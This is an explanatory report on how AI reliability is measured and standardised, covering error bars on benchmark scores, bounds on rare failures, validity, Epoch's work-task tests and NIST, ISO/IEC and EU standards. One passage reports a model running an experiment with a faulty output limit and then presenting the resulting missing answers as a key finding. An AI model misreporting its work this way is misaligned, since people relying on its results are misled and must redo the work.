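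One reason to report a profile, meaning a set of separate results, is that different uses need different strengths. The most accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard ranks third overall and has the best safety score, but its AUROC is 0.54. It could suit a company whose staff check every result, but it would be a poor choice for one that wants to check only the doubtful results, because the agent's confidence hardly distinguishes them from the rest. The first-ranked agent, with an AUROC of 0.75, would do that job better despite being less accurate. Some users don't want a high score on every metric. Rabanser and colleagues note that a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be terrible at its job, and they recommend reporting reliability profiles alongside accuracy.

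The choice of dimensions is also unsettled. Pan and colleagues add recoverability and governability to the Princeton study's four dimensions. They also want benchmarks to report extreme and severe failures rather than averages.

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is unacceptable when a weakness is dangerous. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft for banks and their regulators, proposes a profile with minimum requirements, or floors. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no profile, however good its average performance. The profile covers one agent as a particular institution has set it up, and it states how independently the agent may act, where it may work, which actions it may take and how it is contained. The draft treats an agent with read-only access in a test environment as a different risk from the same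 product with access to live accounts, a difference that a score for the underlying model could not reflect.

Such a profile is harder to compare than a single number, since one agent may be better on some lines and worse on others. Hsu and colleagues partly address this with a version of the profile that includes results from standard conditions, which allow comparison between institutions. Their floors still reduce several results to a yes or a no, and someone has to choose where each floor lies. But one failed requirement decides the outcome, whereas in an average, better results could offset it. A floor also depends on how well the test detects failures, and 26 airline tasks run five times each would probably miss a serious violation that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

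## What test results show about performance in use

Testers see only a sample of what a system will do, so they can't be certain how far any test score is from the result of a much longer test. Confidence scores measure a different kind of uncertainty, the model's uncertainty about its answer to a question. For example, the chatbot that was asked for the fastest marine mammal switched between the falcon and the sailfish, neither of which is a mammal.

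An assistant may give the same answer each time it is asked a particular question, but someone who has asked it only 20 questions still knows little about its accuracy. Asking more questions reduces the evaluator's uncertainty about that accuracy but does not change how much the assistant's answers vary.

### The margin of error on a test score

Suppose a natural history museum wants an assistant to answer visitors' questions about animals. Its staff test one on 200 questions, and it gets 80% right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool, so that the score is an estimate of accuracy over the whole pool. If s is the score and n is the number of questions, the standard error of that estimate is

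SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For the museum, SE = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028. The margin is 5.5 points and the interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. If many testers each drew their own 200 questions, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage, so one misreading can cause several wrong answers. Miller's correction adds the correlations within each group of questions. On results from Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was 1.10 times the simple one for one reading test, 1.88 times for a set of math problems translated into several languages, and 3.05 times for another reading test. If the museum's questions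 were as closely related as those in the last test, its margin would grow from 5.5 to about 17 points.

Part of the error comes from which questions the testers happened to pick, and part from randomness in the model's answers:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

Asking each question several times reduces only the variance that comes from the model answering the same question inconsistently. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance from the choice of questions is then 1/12, and the variance from inconsistent answers is 1/6. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 percentage points with one answer per question and 4.9 points with four. Without more questions, repeated answers cannot reduce it below 4.0 points.

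Miller advises against the seemingly easier remedy of lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance stays the same, and the tester has measured the model at a different setting from the one people will use.

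### Comparing two systems

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two systems are equally good. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a set of tests of professional work, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% ± 4.7 points on one test, Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% ± 4.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% ± 4.9. If these are 95% margins from independent samples, the margin for Sonnet's lead over either of the others is √(4.7² + 4.9²), or 6.8 points. Its lead over Opus is 2.0 ± 6.8, which could easily be chance. Its lead over Fable is 6.9 ± 6.8, which just excludes zero even though the two models' intervals overlap.

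Comparing two systems on the same questions can be more precise, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose a second assistant gets 85% of the museum's 200 questions right. If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the scores differ by 5 ± 7.4 points. But if the assistants had different results on only 14 questions, with the second right on 12 and the first on 2, the margin of error calculated from the difference on each question is 3.6 points, and the second assistant is probably better. Miller recommends that developers publish these paired differences, since readers can't work them out from the two scores alone.

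The same approach shows how long a test needs to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

questions, where v is the variance of the difference on a single question. Miller uses v = 1/9 and d = 0.03, which gives 969, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That value of v leaves out randomness in the answers. Adding 1/6 for each model, as in the earlier example, raises v to 4/9 and the requirement to about 3,900 questions with one answer each.

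### The debate over small tests

Many current tests are far shorter than this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions one with 15 competition math problems and another with 75 machine learning competitions. Expert questions are expensive to produce. Labelling 510 legal contracts for one benchmark cost an estimated $2 million.

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small tests of models whose true accuracy they had set. In tests with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

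The problem is most obvious near a perfect score. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, is one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend:

| Result | Standard interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 right | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 right | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% |
| 160 of 200 right | 74.5% to 85.5% | 73.9% to 85.0% |

In the first row, the standard formula implies that 20 correct answers prove the model is never wrong. In the second, its interval includes impossible values. For the museum's test, the choice of formula hardly matters.

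Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about how likely each level of accuracy is and update it with the results. If every level is assumed to be equally likely at first, 20 correct answers out of 20 give an interval of 84% to 99.9%. The main simulation favors this method because its true accuracies were drawn from the same even spread that the method assumes. When the researchers tried other spreads, Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

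Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. Both papers recommend error bars, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard formula for tests with thousands of questions. They add that a large benchmark often consists of many small sub-tests, each of which needs its own interval. For small tests with groups of related questions, even Miller's correction gave intervals that were too narrow, and the only method that worked was a Bayesian one that modelled the groups explicitly.

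### The test's own questions and others like them

A test score can describe accuracy on the questions in the test or on the wider pool of questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3, argues that the two need different calculations.

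Suppose the museum's assistant gives the same answers every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%, with no margin, because repeating the test would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 5.5 points, because another 200 questions would have given a somewhat different score. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The museum needs to know the generalized accuracy because visitors will ask questions that weren't on the test.

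Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. A simple version gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The difficulties vary around an average, so the method can use results from many models to estimate how difficult a new question would be. The method relies on more assumptions than a plain average of scores, but testers can check some of them against the data.

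Across 22 models and three benchmarks, the method generally gave similar accuracies to the plain average, with narrower intervals. It also separated two patterns that an average doesn't show. A group of models scored about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more from one question to the next than on the fallacy questions. Checking whether repeated answers agree should therefore reveal more of the errors on the fallacy questions than on the table problems.

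On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulties that the question writers had assigned. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the writers judged difficulty badly.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Intervals around an average say little about rare failures. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

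(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 63,000 |

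Showing that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Run one after another at a minute each, they would take about seven months. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 trials. The Princeton group that scored AI agents suggested that unsupervised high-stakes work might need up to 99.999% accuracy, which is equivalent to one failure in 100,000 tasks, but its tests used fewer than 200 different tasks.

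The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 1,000 scenarios 300 times each, and the system either always or never fails in a given scenario, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, so the bound is 0.3%. Failures that the judge misses also raise the bound, which doubles to 6/n if the judge overlooks half of them. The bound applies only to the mix of tasks that the tester sampled, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker who chooses the inputs will succeed.

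Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing under harsher conditions, which is called accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe versions for AI that add corrupted inputs, tool faults or more task cycles. Suppose tools fail in one of every 1,000 tasks, and an agent mishandles 5% of those cases. The agent then fails this way once in 20,000 tasks, a rate that ordinary testing would take a very long time to measure. A tester who causes a tool fault in every trial can estimate the 5% from a few hundred trials, then multiply it by the frequency of tool faults in use. The calculation needs an accurate figure for that frequency, and it leaves out failures under conditions nobody thought to test.

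### Whether the score supports the conclusion

With 200,000 animal questions instead of 200, the museum's margin of error would shrink to about 0.2 points. The score could still be a poor predictor of how well the AI answers visitors' questions if the test consisted of textbook definitions and visitors mostly asked about the exhibits. This is a problem of validity. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one conclusion and not for another.

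Researchers usually distinguish several kinds of evidence. In the museum's case, they would be:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Evidence the museum could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the work in suitable proportions | A comparison of the test questions with a log of visitors' questions |
| Criterion | The score tracks an outcome that matters | Staff ratings of real answers from several assistants with different test scores |
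| Convergent | The score agrees with other measures of the same ability | Results on a separately written animal test |
| Discriminant | The score agrees less with measures of other abilities | Results on a test of following format instructions |

Criterion validity is called predictive when the outcome comes later than the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the abstract quality it is named for, such as reasoning. Convergent and discriminant evidence both help assess it. If a "reasoning" test ranked models almost exactly as a vocabulary test did, and quite differently from other reasoning tests, its name would be misleading.

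*Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine construct validity. It concludes that weak links between tasks and the qualities they are supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research, and it offers a checklist for people who build benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the convergent and discriminant tests to 56 benchmarks. These tests need results from many models on many benchmarks because they check which scores rise and fall together.

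Individual benchmarks often do poorly when inspected. The research group Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are. Practices to support validity are still "only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

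### Two models that tied on an index

Epoch AI's results illustrate the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

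*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the scoring method for an earlier round of the test. The score is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the model's work meets, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the task, because it may have met the easier requirements. In one task, the earlier GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to notice the mistake and redo the work.

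Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can differ from performance at work. Benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, but the models did worst on open-ended tasks that required judgment. Developers also sometimes train models toward a benchmark. A combined index can hide differences between areas. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the earlier Astra scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points lower on software engineering.

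The index matched the work results more closely in the October round, when those two models had nearly equal index scores and each scored 65% on the work tasks. In November, nearly equal index scores went with a large gap in work scores. This is evidence that models with nearly equal index scores can perform differently on work tasks, but it's too little to estimate how well the index predicts work performance in general.

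Chance may account for some of the 17-point gap between the two models. The October round had only 11 tasks. If the November round had about as many, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average gap would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be 10 points.

A different sample of work can also reverse the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expect the best models to matter less. Both rankings could be right for the work sampled. Epoch's tasks are Epoch's own work,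 so they have high content validity for Epoch but less for a law firm.

Even for Epoch, the average understates how much of the work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch has now partly automated that task. Removing tasks once models master them keeps the test difficult, but the score then no longer represents all of the work.

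### Evidence from use

Reliability engineers rely on more than pre-release tests. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a reliability case, a document that states the system's function, its operating envelope, what counts as failure, the metrics, the evidence and the events that would make the evidence outdated. For the museum, the envelope might cover questions about animals, in two languages, answered from the current exhibit guide. The 80% score would then not support claims about how well the system answers questions on ticket refunds.

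The case also has to record exposure (how much the system was used while the failures occurred). Pan and colleagues show why, using reports from companies that tested self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The reports count disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
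| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times as high.

For AI agents, exposure could be measured in hours of work or number of tool calls, but few public records include it. Pan and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The case shows that such errors happen, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many customers asked similar questions. A registry of such incidents has the same limitation.

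After release, monitoring checks whether the original evidence still applies. The museum could track changes in what visitors ask, how often the assistant declines to answer and how often staff correct it. An alarm that responds to small changes will catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms, so the threshold should depend on how much harm late warnings and false alarms would each cause. For agents that can act, Pan and colleagues want a separate system, which the agent can't switch off, to check actions before they take effect. NIST sees a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings.

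Evidence about a system applies only until the system changes. Pan and colleagues require retesting of the affected parts after any change of model, prompt, tool, document collection or policy. They treat each update as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it, because fixing one problem may cause another. The need to retest makes claims about rare failures very hard to maintain. If a developer updates a model every week and each update could affect the whole system, showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 would take about 30 trials a minute, day and night, without a failure, and the developer would have to start again the following week.

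### How well the engineering assumptions fit AI

The simplest reliability calculations assume that failures are independent and that the system stays the same. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption fits AI well. Millions of people may use the same model, so one flaw can cause the same failure for all of them at once. Users also change what they ask as they learn what a system can do, and attackers look for its weaknesses, so even an unchanged model can start to fail more often.

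A backup can be much less reliable than it looks if it tends to fail on the same tasks as the system it backs up. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, and a second agent that checks its work misses 1% of mistakes in general. Multiplying the two rates gives one undetected mistake in 10,000 tasks. But if both agents run on the same model and the checker misses half of the first agent's mistakes, the rate is one in 200. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

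The self-driving data have a milder version of the problem. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling slightly under the simplest model, which treats disengagements as independent. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. When Pan and colleagues widened the margins of error to account for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained significant. The wider margins are more realistic, but they don't explain why the failures cluster, which could be due to new routes or a different mix of cars. Disengagement counts also omit dangerous moments when nobody took over, and they don't measure the number of crashes.

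Pan and colleagues respond that engineers already have methods for repeated, clustered and changing failures, but that AI lacks the data to use them. This is persuasive for a system with a long record and few changes. An agent that its developer updates every few weeks may never get enough exposure on one version to estimate a rare failure rate, and pooling versions would bring back the assumption that the system stays the same. Most studies of agent failures also use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers added themselves, so they can show how a failure happens but not how often it will happen in use. Numerical claims about rare failures depend on independence or stability, unlike stating the envelope, logging exposure and retesting after changes.

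## What standards bodies define and require

A company that has tested its system, logged its failures and stated the conditions it is meant to operate in still has to decide whether its evidence is good enough. Standards could help by defining terms, specifying tests and setting pass marks. So far, official documents define terms and give general advice on testing, but they set very few pass marks.

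*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), better known as ISO/IEC 22989, is a glossary and overview of AI from two international standards organizations. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. The EU AI Act is a law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for loans, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

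### How the definitions differ

NIST takes its definitions of reliability, robustness and accuracy from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary separate from ISO/IEC 22989. The Act doesn't formally define any of the four terms below, so the last column gives what it says about them.

| Term | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 22989 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions | "Property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | High-risk systems must perform consistently throughout their life cycle |
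| Robustness | Maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances" | Maintaining performance "under any circumstances" | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies |
| Accuracy | How close results are to the true values, or to values accepted as true | Not among its trustworthiness terms | The provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use |
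| Trustworthiness | Seven characteristics, with "valid and reliable" as the base | Meeting stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify | One of the Act's general aims |

No system performs equally well under all circumstances, so none would meet the ISO/IEC definition of robustness if a tester took "any circumstances" literally. Almost any system could meet NIST's definition, which requires only "a variety of" circumstances, because two kinds of blur are arguably a variety. To test a system against either definition, someone must first specify which aspect of performance should hold up and against which changes.

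The Act also uses "robustness" more narrowly than many researchers do. In Article 15, the term means coping with errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, while resistance to attackers comes under cybersecurity. A classifier's accuracy under attack on RobustBench would therefore be evidence of cybersecurity under the Act, and its results on a test with typing errors or failed tool calls would be evidence of robustness.

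Reliability as NIST defines it differs from the consistency that the Princeton group measured in AI agents. An agent that fails the same task every time scores perfectly on outcome consistency for that task, but is unreliable by NIST's definition because it doesn't perform as required.

Defining accuracy as closeness to a true value works better for numerical measurements than for free text. A thermometer reading of 19 degrees is close to a true value of 20, but when a chatbot is asked about marine mammals, "sailfish" is no closer to the right answer than "falcon". To score free text, testers have to replace closeness with another criterion, such as a model judge's verdict, and the definition doesn't help them choose one. NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they do in adversarially trained image classifiers.

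Whether a system is trustworthy depends on whose expectations it must meet. A lender may expect a model to predict defaults, while an applicant expects it to explain a refusal, and a model could do one without the other. ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) surveys threats and remedies but specifies no levels of trustworthiness, so nobody can use it to certify that a system is trustworthy enough.

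A term can also have several official meanings within one family of standards. ISO/IEC kept more than one definition of some characteristics in its trustworthiness vocabulary because fields use them differently. An online comparison of ISO/IEC terms, *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, lists three definitions of autonomy. One requires that a system can change its own goal or area of use without outside control, while another requires only that it can work for long periods without people. A robot vacuum cleaner would be autonomous by the second definition but not by the first.

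### No requirement for calibrated confidence

None of these definitions mentions uncertainty or calibration, and neither does Article 15. The nearest term in ISO/IEC 22989 is predictability, a property that lets people make reliable assumptions about a system's output. A well-calibrated confidence score would help with that, but the standard doesn't require one.

The two systems in the comparison of confidence metrics each got six of ten answers right, so under Article 15 both providers would declare an accuracy of 60%. They would not have to report that one system's confidence scores separate every right answer from every wrong one, or that the other's scores match its accuracy, though they could do so voluntarily. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage ways of measuring "any other relevant performance metrics", which could eventually include calibration.

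NIST's framework recommends including measures of uncertainty with test results, but these cover the evaluator's uncertainty about a score, not the model's uncertainty about an answer. An organization could follow this advice by putting a margin of error on its accuracy figure, even if its chatbot reported 99% confidence in every answer.

In *Measure*, part of a companion guide to its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST tells organizations to document any trustworthiness characteristics they won't or can't measure. Calibration is not one of the framework's seven characteristics, so an organization could skip measuring it without documenting the omission. That may change, because NIST is revising the framework.

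### What the ISO/IEC 24029 series tests

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is an overview that sorts tests into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance over a set of inputs, empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgment, and formal methods use mathematics to prove that a network has a certain property. The second part, which ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022) sets out in draft, covers formal methods. It describes four properties that a tester might try to prove:

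- **Stability:** the output stays the same over a stated range of inputs.
- **Sensitivity:** the output changes by no more than a stated amount as the inputs change.
- **Relevance:** the inputs that most affect the output are ones that make sense to a person.
- **Reachability:** a system that acts in steps can, or can't, get into a particular state, such as a collision.

A small example shows how a stability proof works. Suppose a network tells a car to brake when 3s − 2d is above 0, where s is the speed at which the car is approaching an obstacle and d is the distance to it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.3, the result is 0.9, so the car brakes. If each sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. This calculation proves that the car will brake for every combination of errors in that range, which no number of individual tests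 could do. If the errors can reach 0.2, the lowest result is −0.1, and the decision is no longer stable.

Larger networks are harder to prove stable because a simple calculation of ranges can ignore how values depend on each other. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit of the network computes x, another computes 0.9x, and the final score is the first minus the second. The score equals 0.1x, so it is always positive. But a method that records only each unit's range, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.36 to 0.54, gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14. Because this bound is negative, the proof fails even though the network is stable. More precise methods can avoid this, but they need more computation.

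Formal methods are poorly suited to chatbots. A proof needs a precise description of the permitted inputs, and nobody has one that covers every reasonable rewording of a question. It also needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. Such a rule is simple for "brake" and "don't brake", but harder for "orca" and "killer whale", which are different strings with the same meaning. Even a successful proof would show only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Because the standard is a methodology, the tester still has to decide how wide a range of inputs the system should withstand.

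Other international standards may fill some of these gaps. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists projects on the output quality and risks of generative AI, the accuracy of language processing systems and the testing of AI. All were under development in July 2026. The international committee responsible for them had published 44 standards by then and was working on 48 more.

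### NIST's drafts on how to evaluate

NIST has concentrated on how to run evaluations. In January 2026 it released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents on automated benchmarks. The draft covers choosing a benchmark that suits the evaluation's purpose, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST accepts that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose but considers them useful when an organization is short of time, money or expertise. It asked the public which practices were established, which were still emerging, and which terms the glossary should define.

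Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers behind the Princeton agent tests, supports the draft's structure but argues that it focuses on capability, even though NIST's own framework makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthiness. The draft treats the number of attempts at each question mainly as a trade-off between cost and statistical uncertainty. The comment recommends making repeated attempts a basic requirement, because a single run can't measure consistency.

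The researchers also noted that the draft doesn't cover asking a system for its confidence. They warned anyone who does this that mistakes in the answer key distort calibration more than accuracy. An agent that correctly solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the customer service tasks with known grading errors, nearly every agent's predictability score improved.

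Their comment suggests that a benchmark report should also say whether people will check the system's work. An agent with 90% accuracy might be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but not good enough to act alone. Adding this information would be simple and would discourage readers from treating one score as approval for every use.

The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Other bodies already rely on the draft. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a July guide to AI evaluations, refers readers to AI 800-2 and the Princeton study for advice on agents, which it does not cover. It also leaves out attack testing and how to interpret results.

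In August, NIST released a draft framework with a broader scope, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework describes a four-stage method that an organization can use to design its own assessment. The assessment consists of "events" that produce data on whatever the organization wants to measure. The museum with the animal assistant, for example, might combine a written test with a trial among visitors, and measure accuracy and how often staff have to step in.

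NIST's first question to the public was how to define the four words in TEVV. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. The museum's assistant could pass verification by answering 80% of a fixed set of questions, but fail validation because visitors ask about other things.

"Validation" can mean a trial in realistic use, but machine learning researchers use the word for a step in building a system. The EU AI Act follows their usage. It defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings, and testing data as data for an independent check. A developer who has tuned a confidence threshold on 500 validation questions can't also use them as independent evidence that the threshold works. If developers report only that they "validated" a system, readers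 can't tell which kind of validation they did.

Comments on AI 200-2 closed on October 6, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised version since. Another NIST draft, from November 9, gives a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI, including attacks on agents. According to NIST (2026), the draft classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which are also the elements of a threat model. It is open for comment until December 18.

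NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on November 24, with comments open until February 22. "Uplift" is how much better people can do something with a system's help. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. A NIST document that uses "SI" does not necessarily describe a more advanced kind of system than earlier documents that use "AI".

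### Europe's unfinished standards

For companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU, European standards matter more than NIST's guidance because they can have legal effect. The EU AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations. Once the EU cites one of their standards in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but it has to show that its system meets those requirements.

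The standard for accuracy and robustness has fallen behind. CEN and CENELEC planned it as Part 2 of a series on trustworthiness, numbered prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft). DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project listing from Germany's standards body, gives September 9, 2025 as the start of work. The listing is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes a standard on transparency.

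By July 2026, the Luxembourg data sheet listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, with no part for accuracy or robustness. On August 4, the committee started separate projects for them. DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, with no draft of either so far.

The listings don't include a reason for the change. Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, and giving each its own part moved accuracy and robustness later in the series. The split may have let the committee move ahead with easier subjects such as logging, since a standard can specify what a company should log without setting how accurate the system must be.

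Work on a standard for resistance to attack is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, or prEN 18282, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the target date for that stage. CEN and CENELEC forecast publication on January 12, 2027. The draft includes requirements for adversarial testing, with sections on choosing relevant attacks, stating what the attacker knows and setting acceptance criteria. It defines an adversarial example as a slightly altered input, but treats instructions hidden in web pages or documents as a separate kind of attack. Attacks written in ordinary text are therefore not subject to a limit on how much the input changes.

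The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and a provider may replace a measure that isn't reasonably attainable if it can justify the alternative. The draft also focuses on attacks by unauthorized outsiders. A lender that made its own model seem unsure about certain applicants in order to reject them would fall outside that focus.

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the standards committee time to publish, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act*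 (2026).

The extra time may not be enough to finish the parts on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 will have taken about 16 months from the start of its project to a draft dated January 2027. If Parts 4 and 5 take as long, their drafts will appear around the beginning of December 2027, just as the duties begin, and national bodies will still have to comment and vote. The committee could move faster, since it had planned a standard on these subjects before August 2026. But a company preparing a stand-alone system probably can't count on a finished standard.

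### One standard for every sector or one for each use

People also disagree about how specific standards such as Parts 4 and 5 should be. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as giving concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy that are not specific to any sector. NIST plans a similarly general standard on testing, which it says will not focus on specific methods. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* set out the planned standard's structure in 2025.

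Companies have good reasons to want general standards. A developer that sells one model to a hospital, a bank and a museum could use the same terms and records for all three. General standards also last longer. If a standard named a particular benchmark, developers could train toward it, and models might master it before the committee finished the standard. People who advised NIST wanted standards that would keep pace with AI and prevent a patchwork of rules. TechNet (2025), a US trade group whose members include leading AI developers, welcomed NIST's plan for an overarching framework.

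Critics reply that a general standard may leave the hardest decisions to the company being judged. Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness depends on the use, the data and the model, so providers need to know which changes to test and which metrics suit their case. Accuracy of 80% could be an "appropriate level" for the museum but dangerously low for a system that reads scans. NIST states that "context is crucial" in measuring AI, and that how to evaluate a component can change with the setting.

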